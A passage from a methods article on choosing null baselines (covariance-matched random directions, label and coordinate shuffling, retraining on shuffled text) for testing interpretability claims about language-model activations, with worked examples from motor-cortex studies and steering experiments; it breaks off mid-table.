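The statistic must be calculated for each draw exactly as for the real direction, including any projection or rescaling. If a claim compares two estimated directions, the null should compare two draws. Kimmel and colleagues did this with every pair among 10,000 draws. If one direction is a fixed reference, the draws should be compared with that reference, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how much variance lies along it. The p-value in the pseudocode tests for unusually high overlap. Testing for separation requires counting the draws at or below the observed value instead.

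To test a subspace of k dimensions, draw k vectors and use an orthonormal basis of their span in place of v.

### Which activations should set the covariance?

The activations used to estimate the covariance should match the claim being tested. For a claim about refusal at a particular layer and the last token of a chat prompt, they should come from that layer and token position, on similar prompts. Tokens from one text resemble each other, so a few tokens from each of many texts give a better estimate of the covariance than many tokens from a few texts. Reblitz-Richardson found that massive activations can push the null close to the statistic's maximum, where a real effect can't stand out, so the activations need checking for them at this stage.

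If the data include both sides of the contrast being tested, the concept adds to the covariance. As in the earlier example of two classes of text, most of the variance along the concept vector may come from the gap between the two sides, so the draws are weighted toward the direction being tested. Subtracting each side's mean before computing C prevents this. Computing C from the pooled data without this step gives a stricter baseline, because it treats the gap as ordinary variation.

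For their main test, Kimmel and colleagues decided against keeping only the top principal components. Doing so could remove noise, but it would confine the random directions to the same small subspace and overstate the probability of matching the real direction by chance. Luo and colleagues deliberately use a confined null, drawing directions uniformly from the span of the top eight components. Two such directions have a typical cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35, in any model. This null controls for whether a direction lies in the dominant subspace, but it gives the eighth component as much weight as the first and excludes everything outside the eight.

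### The mean, differences and real activations

Whether to add the mean back depends on what the draws replace. Raw activations contain the common mean, so draws that replace them should include it. Subtraction removes it from difference-of-means vectors, and if their draws kept it, the draws would be so similar to each other that almost no pair of concept vectors would look related by comparison.

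Taking the difference of two draws also removes the mean. For Gaussian draws, this is equivalent to drawing once with mean zero, because the difference has covariance 2C and normalising removes the factor of 2.

With real activations, the difference does more. Lee and Heimersheim justify it by writing an activation as a constant b plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ. Subtracting one activation from another gives

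x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the constant. If the model represents its features as directions, the difference is a mixture of those features. Some have a negative sign, which may have no meaning in the model. Neither activation should be the one the experiment changes, for the reason found in the GPT-2 experiments.

Using the difference between two randomly chosen activations as the direction requires no covariance estimate and preserves the data's clusters and extreme values. But these differences can contain the concept being tested. If half of the texts are in English and half in Mandarin, about half of all random pairs differ in language, and their differences point partly along the language direction. In GPT-2, differences between real activations and Gaussian directions had nearly the same effect on predictions.

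Gaussian draws also suit difference-of-means vectors because an average over many independent activations is close to Gaussian even when single activations are not. The difference between the means of two randomly chosen groups of texts therefore behaves much like a draw from the null. This argument does not apply to probes, and covariance-matched draws are a poor null for the weights of a least-squares probe. If we fit such a probe to random labels, its weights have a covariance proportional to the inverse of Σ, so they favour directions in which activations vary least.

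### Why a Gaussian?

Many distributions share a given mean and covariance, including some with clusters, skew, or occasional extreme values. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of these, so it adds the least structure beyond the mean and covariance. A statistic that exceeds this null must therefore reflect something other than those two quantities. If the statistic stays within the null, Quigley concludes only that the test could not distinguish it from a consequence of the covariance.

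A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, but this no longer holds once every draw is scaled to length 1. Quigley therefore compares the participation ratio of the normalised draws with that of the normalised data, and treats a gap of more than three null standard deviations as a failed match. Draws can pass this check even if the rest of their covariance doesn't match the data's.

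### Too few samples

A covariance estimated from n activations has rank at most n − 1. With 240 texts and 4,096 dimensions, every draw lies in the same 239-dimensional subspace, so pairs of draws resemble each other more than unrelated directions should. The null's overlap is therefore too high, which makes real overlap harder to detect and separation too easy to claim.

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage mixes the estimate with an isotropic covariance that has the same total variance:

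C_LW = (1 − α) C + α (tr C / d) I

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is chosen to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. Any positive α gives every direction some variance, which restores full rank. But the added part is isotropic, so the draws spread more evenly across directions than the data do.

The size of this bias follows from the formula for the best weight. The table assumes independent Gaussian activations with 4,096 dimensions and a true participation ratio of 160. The typical chance cosine is then 0.08.

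| Texts | Chance cosine without shrinkage | Best weight α | Chance cosine with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 240 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With 50 texts, the estimated chance level is twice the true value without shrinkage and half the true value with it. The shrinkage weight that best estimates the covariance matrix does not give the best null. Since the estimates with and without shrinkage err in opposite directions, running the test both ways gives a rough range for the true chance level. Collecting more text is better, and in this example the problem almost disappears by 2,000 texts.

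### Preparing and moving in motor cortex

The best-known precedent for this null is *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016), a study of two monkeys trained to touch one of eight targets on a screen. The monkeys saw the target, then had to wait for a signal before reaching. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and compared their activity in two 300-millisecond windows, one during the wait and one around the movement.

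Most theories held that preparation and movement use overlapping patterns of activity. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues found the ten principal components that captured the most variance in each window. They then asked how much of the preparatory variance the movement components captured, relative to the most that any ten dimensions could capture:

A = tr(Dᵀ C_prep D) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

The columns of D are the ten movement components, C_prep is the covariance during preparation, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are its ten largest eigenvalues. This alignment index is 1 if the movement components capture as much preparatory variance as the preparatory components do, and 0 if they capture none. It was close to 0 in both monkeys.

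An isotropic null would have made this look unremarkable, since ten random dimensions out of 127 contain only about 8% of the variance on average. But the neurons' activity doesn't fill all 127 dimensions, so Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance from activity at all times in the task and used it to draw 10,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces.

The preparation and movement subspaces overlapped less than random subspaces drawn from the same space (P < 0.001, one-tailed), so the comparison with the matched null strengthened the claim that they are separate. To see why the baseline rises, suppose that the two windows each used ten dimensions equally and shared none. The data would then fill 20 dimensions, and random ten-dimensional subspaces would have an index of about 0.5.

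Before the analysis, the researchers rescaled each neuron's activity by roughly its range of firing rates so that a few very active neurons wouldn't dominate the covariance. A linear map predicted activity in the movement subspace almost perfectly from earlier activity in the preparatory subspace (R² of 0.95 and 0.97). So low overlap shows that two signals can be read out separately, but it doesn't rule out one driving the other.

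The index also depends on the number of components. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025), which used 15 components, points out that the index is always 1 if the subspaces include every dimension. With a single component, it can be low just because the largest component differs, even if the others are shared.

### Noise can pass for separation

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, applied the method to people. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 participants who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. They made separate maps of how each neuron's firing depended on the position of the participant, the prey and, in some sessions, a predator. The alignment index between the participants' own maps and the others was 0.12 to 0.17. They then drew 1,000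 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the combined covariance of each pair of maps. In every comparison, the real index was significantly lower than those from the random subspaces (p < 0.001).

This p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. Each map has only 36 positions, so the combined covariance of two standardised maps has rank at most 70. If both maps were pure noise, ten components from one would capture about 1.4% of the other's variance, because they span only 10 of 726 dimensions. Random subspaces drawn from the combined covariance would capture about 14%, so noise alone would look like separation.

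One can check for this by comparing each map with a second estimate of itself. When Chericoni and colleagues divided the trials in half, the covariances of the two sets of self maps were no more alike than those of the self and chosen-prey maps (p = 0.48). A neuron-by-neuron measure gave clearer evidence of a difference, with a similarity of 0.13 between the self and chosen-prey maps and 0.22 between maps of the same agent from separate halves. This result is stronger evidence that the maps differ than the comparison with random subspaces.

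Noise is less likely to explain the reaching result, because two dimensions captured about 70% of the preparatory variance, and noise spread over a hundred neurons would be unlikely to do that. Still, any claim of separation should come with both baselines. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) builds its chance level from subsets of the same data, because noise and small samples push the index below 1 even when the true subspace is identical. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) finds one state's components in half of that state's data and measures the variance they capture in the other half. This keeps noise from inflating the index's denominator, but the index can then exceed 1.

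### Surrogates for whole datasets

Random directions drawn from the data's covariance reproduce correlations between neurons but contain no information about time, which is a problem when testing claims about change or stability. Kimmel and colleagues asked whether the direction representing a reward stayed the same during a trial. Firing rates change smoothly, so directions from neighbouring moments are similar anyway. The same problem arises across layers of the residual stream, where even meaningless pseudo-concepts had cosines near 0.9. Shuffling time points would preserve the correlations between neurons but destroy the smoothness, while shuffling conditions would do the reverse.

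Elsayed and Cunningham's 2017 method generates entire artificial datasets instead. The data form a three-dimensional table indexed by time, neuron and condition. The method finds the highest-entropy distribution whose means and covariances along all three dimensions match the real data on average, then samples from it. This extends the argument for the Gaussian from single activations to a whole recording. Kimmel and colleagues generated 1,000 such datasets and counted a representation as stable only if it was significantly more stable than in the artificial data. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* adds the covariance constraints in stages, starting with time alone, which helps identify which kind of correlation produces an effect.

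The null values can be large. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to hold a simulated arm steady and tested whether the network's activity rotated through its space over time. A purely rotational model explained 55% of how the activity changed. The median for the artificial datasets was 27%, so about half of the fit would be expected from smoothness and correlation alone. The fit to the network's activity was still significantly higher than the null (p = 0.001).

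However, the excess did not show what caused the rotation. Many researchers had taken rotation as a sign that motor cortex generates movements through its internal connections, but Kalidindi and colleagues also found it in networks trained without recurrent connections. They did not use the test on the arm's six muscles because they found it unreliable with fewer than 30 signals.

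## When does the covariance-matched null fail?

A covariance-matched null can be so high that almost no real result could exceed it. Reblitz-Richardson had this problem when testing whether a model's refusal direction lies inside its representation of morality. The study built difference-of-means vectors from moral texts and measured how much of another direction's length lies in the three-dimensional subspace they span. For both these projections and the cosines between pairs of directions, the null used random vectors drawn with the activations' covariance.

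| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | 95th percentile of null cosines | PR before repair | PR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

In Qwen, two directions would need an absolute cosine above 0.995 to count as significantly similar. This null is saturated, meaning it is so close to the maximum of 1 that only near-duplicates could pass. OLMo-3 has a lower null, possibly because the model normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that extra normalisation of this kind shrinks extreme values.

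A high null can still leave room to detect an effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared six-dimensional subspaces across model families and found an overlap of 0.698. A null that kept the size of each word's displacement but randomised its direction gave 0.636. The difference of 0.062 was small, but its 95% interval, 0.056 to 0.070, excluded zero.

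### Why the random directions agree

Each draw is a sum of independent parts, one along each principal axis:

z = √λ₁ g₁v₁ + √λ₂ g₂v₂ + …

Here the g's are standard normal numbers and the v's are the axes. If λ₁ accounts for nearly all the variance, the first term outweighs the others unless g₁ is close to zero, so nearly every draw, once scaled to length 1, points close to v₁ or −v₁. With a 95th percentile of 0.995, about half of all pairs would have an absolute cosine above 0.96.

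Real directions can collapse in the same way. In Qwen, the difference-of-means vectors for ethics and morality had an absolute cosine of 0.90, which is 54 isotropic standard deviations from zero in the model's 3,584 dimensions. But roughly 30% of pairs from the saturated null would have a lower absolute cosine. We can't tell from either comparison whether the vectors share moral content, because both vectors may contain the outlier direction.

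The projection null is harder to interpret. If every draw is close to v₁ or −v₁, its projection onto the moral subspace is about as long as v₁'s. The null's 95th percentile was 0.92 in Qwen and 0.36 in Llama. Llama's value is well below the maximum, but it may mostly reflect the angle between one outlier direction and the subspace. A null can therefore be uninformative even when it is far from its maximum.

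### One coordinate or several?

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the collapse to one coordinate that carries essentially all the variance, but the reported shares are only 59% and 32%. The 59% share belongs to coordinate 458, the outlier in Qwen. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any coordinate's variance, so the participation ratio there can be at most 1/0.59², or about 2.9. The reported ratio of 1.0 is within that limit, but it requires nearly all the variance to lie along a single direction. Coordinate 458 can account for only about 59% of that direction's squared length, so other coordinates must vary with it.

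This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the coordinates with massive activations spike together in almost fixed proportions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) lists two such coordinates, 458 and 2570, for Qwen2-VL-7B, a related model.

The null's reported 95th percentiles, 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, are also evidence of a shared direction. If only coordinate 458 stood out in Qwen and the remaining variance were thinly spread, the 95th percentile would be about 0.74. The same assumption for Llama's 32% coordinate gives about 0.5. A single dominant direction that accounts for the participation ratios would give about 0.99 or higher in Qwen and about 0.9 in Llama, close to the reported values.

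Delisle and Tan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the first principal component in the middle layer of several models and found that it held 99.9% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Deleting coordinate 458 would not fix the null's saturation, because about 41% of the original variance would remain, nearly all of it still along one direction.

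### Leaving out attention sinks

Qwen's activations don't always produce a saturated null. Reblitz-Richardson measured a participation ratio of 42 in the same model at the last content token of a request, so that sample must contain different activations from the one with a ratio of 1.0. The most likely difference is attention-sink tokens, which the study's repair excludes.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how much influence one token can have. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the total squared length of all the others. Without centering, one direction must hold at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In a text of 128 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, that is 10,000/10,127, or about 99%.

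Dropping the first token doesn't fix the problem in every model. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share of the variance after excluding different tokens, using texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers such as the one that opens a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
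| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Llama, dropping the first position removes the extreme values only if the text begins with the model's usual start marker. Without that marker, some later tokens still have extreme values. These tokens may be delimiters, since Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines can trigger the same amplification.

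Qwen2.5 barely improves. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that massive activations in this family appear in every token's representation, which may be the reason. For this explanation to hold, their size must also vary a lot between tokens, because a value that was the same for every token would shift the mean and leave the covariance unchanged.

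Excluding activations by length can catch extreme tokens wherever they occur. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped the 0.8% of activations that were longer than five times the median, which cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because at layer 30 a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%.

### Standardising, and a case where two repairs disagreed

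Reblitz-Richardson's main repair also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, estimated without sink tokens from activations at the same position and in the same prompt format. Including sink tokens can inflate it. In the earlier example, where one token in 1,000 has a value of 10,000, the standard deviation is about 316, and dividing by that would almost erase the coordinate for ordinary tokens.

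The concept directions and the null must both be recomputed in the standardised space. The participation ratios then rose to 39 in Qwen, 89 in Llama and 94 in OLMo, giving typical chance cosines of 0.16, 0.11 and 0.10. These figures combine the effects of standardising and excluding sinks. As a check, the repair should not change the conclusions in a model that didn't need it, and it didn't change them in OLMo.

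The study's second repair was to delete every coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance. The two repairs led to opposite conclusions about whether the refusal direction overlaps with the moral subspace more than control directions do.

| Repair | Refusal direction's projection | Controls' projection | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise every coordinate | 0.20 | 0.10 | More overlap than the controls |
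| Delete coordinates above 5% of variance | 0.21 | 0.45–0.55 | Less overlap than the controls |

The conclusion flipped because the controls' projections were about five times larger after deletion than after standardising, while the refusal direction's projection hardly changed. One possible reason is that the outlier direction also runs through coordinates that each hold less than 5% of the variance. Deletion would leave those coordinates in place, and the controls could still align with them.

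That would favour standardising, but standardising can also flatten differences in variance that the model uses. Reblitz-Richardson found the same disagreement in Llama and concluded that the measurement needs a different token position or prompt format, not another correction to the null. This seems right, since the two results don't show which correction to trust. Changing the token position can remove the outlier. At Llama's control token, just before the reply, the 95th percentile of the projection null was 0.148, and standardising only lowered it to 0.114.

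### When a known effect falls below the null

The null can also fail without an outlier coordinate. At OLMo's control token, the largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance, but the 95th percentile of the projection null was 0.557, and standardising lowered it only to 0.52. The null was high because the activations at that token had a participation ratio of 14.7.

Reblitz-Richardson caught this with a positive control, a case known to contain the effect, by leaving out one moral direction at a time and projecting it onto the moral subspace. A moral direction should pass a test for moral content, but the projections were only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile. A similarly weak projection for the refusal direction would not have shown that it lacked moral content, because the test failed to detect moral content even in directions built to contain it.

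The control may also have failed because the model doesn't represent moral content consistently at this token, in which case the control was not a known positive there. Either way, a low projection at that position can't establish that refusal and morality are separate.

A position can be usable even if its participation ratio is low. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio before standardising was 9.4, lower than OLMo's, but the positive control's projection still exceeded the null (0.53 against 0.48). The positive control is therefore a better guide to whether a position is usable than any fixed threshold for the ratio.

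Validating a test in one model doesn't show that it works in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used positive controls to check a test that measures the effects of deleting directions. In Pythia-160M, the controls met the study's criterion and the test detected 90% of the known directions. In Pythia-410M, deleting the control directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test.

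A positive control can also be too easy to detect. Luo and colleagues found that a vector for continuing English text in French beat all three of their null families in Qwen3-14B, with an average effect of 12.5. This shows that a steering vector can pass their test, but not that the test would detect an effect one tenth as large. Their detoxification vector had an average effect of 1.12 and did not pass.

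Researchers therefore also need to calculate the smallest effect their test could reliably detect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) gives an example from physiological data. Its positive controls passed, but 30 trials per person were too few for the analysis of individuals to detect any plausible effect.

### Does matching the covariance remove the effect being tested?

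A more general objection is that the covariance may include variation due to the concept itself. When the activations come from both sides of a contrast, random draws tend to align with the concept's direction, so a direction related to the concept will look ordinary compared with them.

Including the gap between two classes in the covariance can greatly raise the null's threshold. Suppose the gap supplies 20% of the total variance, and the rest is spread evenly over 40 dimensions that include the concept direction. For random draws from the pooled covariance, the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine with the concept is about 0.73. Subtracting each class's mean before computing the covariance lowers it to about 0.31. A second direction with a cosine of 0.5 would exceed the threshold only if the class means were subtracted.

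A data-matched null can draw its directions from a subspace that contains most of the direction being tested, as happened in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment. They drew null directions from the top eight principal components, and the cosines with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.338. The expected value is 0.354 if the vector lies entirely within those components, which implies that they contained roughly 90% of its squared length.

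Draws closer in direction to the steering vector tended to have larger effects on behaviour (rank correlation 0.84). The 95th percentile of the null effects was 3.84, up from 2.35 for isotropic directions. The steering vector's effect, 4.23, still exceeded those of all 320 draws, so the stricter null narrowed the margin without making the test impossible to pass.

Whether this strictness is a flaw depends on the claim. It is a flaw when testing whether a concept accounts for much of the model's variance, because the null already includes that variance. A test of whether two concept directions are related needs the stricter null, since the directions could look similar only because both tend to follow high-variance directions. Subtracting class means removes the concept's variance between classes from the null, but any variation within each class remains.

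The main reply to the objection is that a result above the null supports the conclusion that there is structure beyond the covariance, while a result within the null supports no conclusion. The concept could still be present, because it may have helped produce the covariance. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies the same rule to failed controls in general, treating the claim as "not established" rather than false.

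Quigley compared word embeddings with covariance-matched nulls and found a clear difference on one statistic but not on another. The first uses distances between near neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the points fill locally. It was 26 to 27 for GloVe and Word2Vec and 61 to 71 for their nulls, so these embeddings have local structure that their covariance doesn't explain. The second measures how tree-like the points are, and it stayed within two standard deviations of the null's mean. Random points with the same covariance produce similarly low values, so low values alone don't show a tree-like geometry, although they had seemed to favour one. The embeddings could still have tree-like structure that this test can't detect.

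An effect can exceed the covariance-matched null without being specific to the concept. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, then tested whether the models used this cue when explaining their answers. In one model, intervening along a direction fitted to the cue had more effect than using a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from something that fitting produces even without the correct labels and that a random draw from the covariance does not reproduce.

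## What does shuffling test that random directions do not?

Shuffling rearranges real data and repeats some or all of the analysis, so, unlike drawing random directions, it can reveal effects that the analysis itself creates. Researchers use the word "shuffling" for three different procedures.

| Procedure | Keeps | Destroys | A result beyond the null suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute each coordinate across samples | Each coordinate's values, including the common mean | Correlations between coordinates | Several coordinates vary together in a structured way |
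| Permute labels and rebuild the direction | The activations and the method of building a direction | The link between labels and activations | The labels match something in the activations |
| Permute the words of the training text and retrain | Word frequencies and the training method | Which words occur together | The model learned the structure from context |

### Permuting each coordinate

Take four texts whose activations have two coordinates.

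| Text | Original activation | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Here the shuffle moves only the first coordinate's values to other texts, which is enough to remove the correlation. Each coordinate still takes the values 2, 1, −1 and −2, so its mean and variance don't change. But the participation ratio rises from 1 to 2, because the original points lie on a line and the shuffled points have equal variance in every direction.

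This null depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same four activations become (2.8, 0), (1.4, 0), (−1.4, 0) and (−2.8, 0). Shuffling each coordinate now only reorders the texts, and the cloud remains a line. Covariance-matched draws don't have this problem, because rotating the data rotates the draws in the same way.

The coordinate-shuffled null keeps the large mean and variance of a rogue dimension, but it scatters extreme values that normally occur together on one token across different tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction holds nearly all the variance. Shuffling would reduce the largest direction's share of the variance to 59%, which is the share coordinate 458 holds alone.

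*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a permutation that is easy to confuse with this one. It reorders the coordinates differently in each of eight experimental conditions. Each condition's cloud of activations keeps its shape, but a direction in one condition no longer corresponds to the same direction in another. This suits a test of whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on the rest. But in a model with rogue dimensions, the reordering would also move the outliers to different coordinates in each condition. The real data could then score above the null because the conditions share outliers, even if they don't share a direction for the concept.

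### Permuting labels and rebuilding the direction

Suppose three pairs of honest and dishonest prompts have activation differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The difference-of-means vector is their average, (3, 0). Swapping the labels within a pair flips the sign of its difference, and the null consists of the averages that result from these swaps.

| Pair with swapped labels | Rebuilt vector | Length | Cosine with the real vector |
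|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| First | (1, −0.67) | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Second | (1, 0.67) | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Third | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The other four ways of swapping labels give the negatives of these vectors. Apart from the real vector and its negative, the rebuilt vectors are much shorter than the real one because the differences partly cancel, but they still point in nearly the same direction or its opposite. A test that uses length would separate the real labels from most of the swapped ones, but a test that rescales every vector to the same length would mostly compare the real vector with near copies of itself and their negatives.

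The direction must be rebuilt after each shuffle, because skipping this step can make a non-significant result look significant. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions in 75 social roles at five levels of scale, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They subtracted the average activation for small-scale roles from the average for large-scale ones to get an axis, and the roles fell along it almost in order of scale (rank correlation 0.947). When they kept that axis and shuffled the levels, none of 20,000 shuffles reached that correlation, but when they rebuilt the axis after each shuffle, about 13% did (p = 0.131).

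The small p-value doesn't account for the axis having been built from the same labels. The larger one probably reflects the shape of the role space. One component holds 53% of the variance among roles and nearly coincides with the axis, so an arbitrary contrast between roles may often pick it up too. The evidence that the roles follow an order is still good. In a separate experiment, axes built from seven subject areas, such as housing and education, ordered the levels in an eighth area that was not used to build them.

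Researchers also have to decide which labels can be swapped with each other. *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of paralinguistic variation (how something is said), sorted features from different sentences into 80 classes. It shuffled the labels separately within each sentence, since applying one permutation to every sentence would only rename the classes and leave the accuracy unchanged. Accuracy was 9.5% with the real labels. With shuffled labels it averaged 1.2% and never reached 9.5% in 1,000 shuffles.

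Comparing two directions can require shuffling two sets of labels together. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) built one direction for how strongly a game's payoffs favour an action and another for whether the model chooses that action. Payoffs influence choices, so the two sets of labels are correlated, and that correlation alone would make the directions similar. To preserve it, they shuffled the labels across games but kept each game's two labels paired. In the final layer of GPT-OSS-120B, the angle between the two real directions was 39 degrees (cosine 0.78). This would look highly unusual against an isotropic null, which is centred on 90 degrees, but it was not unusual among the angles from shuffled labels (p = 0.28).

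### Retraining on shuffled text

Both of these procedures use an already trained model. One can test whether a property comes from the text or from the training method by destroying the text's structure and training a new model on the result.

| Training text | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the cat drank milk | the king wore gold |
| Shuffled | milk the king drank | wore the cat gold |

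Shuffling words across the lines of the training text keeps each word's frequency and each line's length, but "cat" no longer shares a line with "milk". Anything that a model trained on the shuffled text has in common with the original model must come from word frequencies, line lengths or the training method.

This null is practical for word embeddings, which take little compute to train, but for a large language model it would mean repeating the training run. Quigley couldn't apply it directly even to the released GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, and instead trained new embeddings on 500 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia, then on three shuffled copies of that text.

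### Three nulls on word embeddings

Quigley first compared the released embeddings with isotropic, covariance-matched and coordinate-shuffled nulls. Each comparison used 2,000 words, 300 coordinates and ten null draws, with every vector scaled to length 1. The estimate of local dimension uses the distances r₁ to r₂₀ from a word to its 20 nearest neighbours:

m = 1 / average of ln(r₂₀/rⱼ), for j = 1 to 19

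In a high-dimensional cloud the nearest neighbours are all at similar distances, so the logarithms are small and m is large. The formula underestimates dimension in high-dimensional spaces. The matched Gaussians, for example, fill all 300 dimensions but scored only 61 and 71. The embeddings' lower values are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of the Gaussians.

Neighbourhood overlap measures the extent to which nearby words share neighbours. The hyperbolicity ratio is lower for more tree-like data. The largest hub is the number of links the best-connected word has in a graph that joins each word to its 15 nearest neighbours. The last three columns give the distance from each null's mean, in that null's standard deviations.

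| Statistic | Embedding | Value | Isotropic | Covariance-matched | Coordinate-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | GloVe | 25.9 | −99 | −118 | −118 |
| | Word2Vec | 27.2 | −97 | −125 | −121 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | GloVe | 0.167 | +235 | +45 | +32 |
| | Word2Vec | 0.134 | +169 | +146 | +221 |
| Hyperbolicity ratio | GloVe | 0.095 | +3.7 | −1.3 | +1.5 |
| | Word2Vec | 0.086 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
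| Largest hub | GloVe | 257 | +184 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| | Word2Vec | 113 | +67 | +2.6 | +8.5 |

The isotropic null makes almost everything look significant. The covariance-matched and coordinate-shuffled nulls are more useful together, because each preserves something the other does not. If a value is outside the covariance-matched null but within the coordinate-shuffled one, the coordinates' separate distributions are enough to produce it. If it is outside only the coordinate-shuffled null, the covariance is enough, as with Word2Vec's largest hub. If it is outside both, neither property explains it alone, though a combination might. A value within both, such as the hyperbolicity ratio, gives no evidence of further structure.

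The usual threshold of 3 null standard deviations is too low here, because two of the statistics moved by that much when Quigley drew a second sample of GloVe words. This suggests a threshold nearer 7. Local dimension and neighbourhood overlap still pass this higher threshold.

Retraining then showed the source of the low local dimension. Skip-gram is the type of algorithm Word2Vec uses. The shuffled rows are averages over three models.

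| Method | Training text | Local dimension | Covariance-matched null | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Original | 27.2 | 61.0 | −33.8 |
| Skip-gram | Shuffled | 71.1 | 75.6 | −4.6 |
| GloVe | Original | 32.1 | 53.7 | −21.6 |
| GloVe | Shuffled | 42.2 | 38.2 | +4.0 |

Skip-gram kept only 13% of its deficit after shuffling, and GloVe kept none, so most of the deficit depends on which words occur together. The evidence comes from one corpus and one original model per method, but the differences between the original and shuffled results are far larger than the variation between shuffles.

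Neighbourhood overlap was harder to interpret. The shuffled skip-gram models reproduced 91% of the original model's excess overlap, but they did so through a few very large hubs. Their best-connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in the original. Because two different structures gave nearly the same overlap, we can't infer from it what produced the overlap in the original, or conclude that context hardly matters.

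A result can pass the covariance-matched and coordinate-shuffled nulls and still fail the retraining null. Without scaling vectors to length 1, GloVe's hyperbolicity ratio was 5.3 standard deviations below the covariance-matched null and 9.8 below the coordinate-shuffled null, which looks like strong evidence of a tree-like space. But models trained on shuffled Wikipedia text reproduced the whole deficit, so word frequency and vector length are enough to produce it.

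### Matching by effect on the output

Another problem in steering experiments is deciding how strongly to apply the null directions. Researchers usually give them the same length as the real vector, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tried to switch models between Chinese and English, and found that random directions of matched length shifted some larger Qwen models substantially towards English.

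Luo and colleagues matched the directions on side effects instead, adjusting each one's strength until its average KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They searched for these strengths without using the behaviour score, so the search couldn't favour any direction on that score.

The formula KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv shows what this changes. If the divergence has to equal κ, the strength is c = √(2κ / vᵀFv). With s as the behaviour score, the change in behaviour is then roughly

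Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose two directions of equal length raise the behaviour score at the same rate, but one has four times the sensitivity vᵀFv. They have the same effect when matched by length, but when matched by divergence, the more sensitive one gets half the strength and so has half the effect. Divergence is matched only on the chosen prompts and the first 16 generated tokens, so side effects could still differ elsewhere.

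### A steering vector against three nulls

Luo and colleagues compared the sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, which had an effect of 4.23, with three nulls of 320 draws each. They adjusted the p-values for these comparisons and had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. The sign-randomised null is a label shuffle that reverses a random selection of the pair differences and rebuilds the vector.

| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Spread (SD) of cosines with the real vector | Cosines of at least 0.5 |
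|---|---|---|---|---|---|
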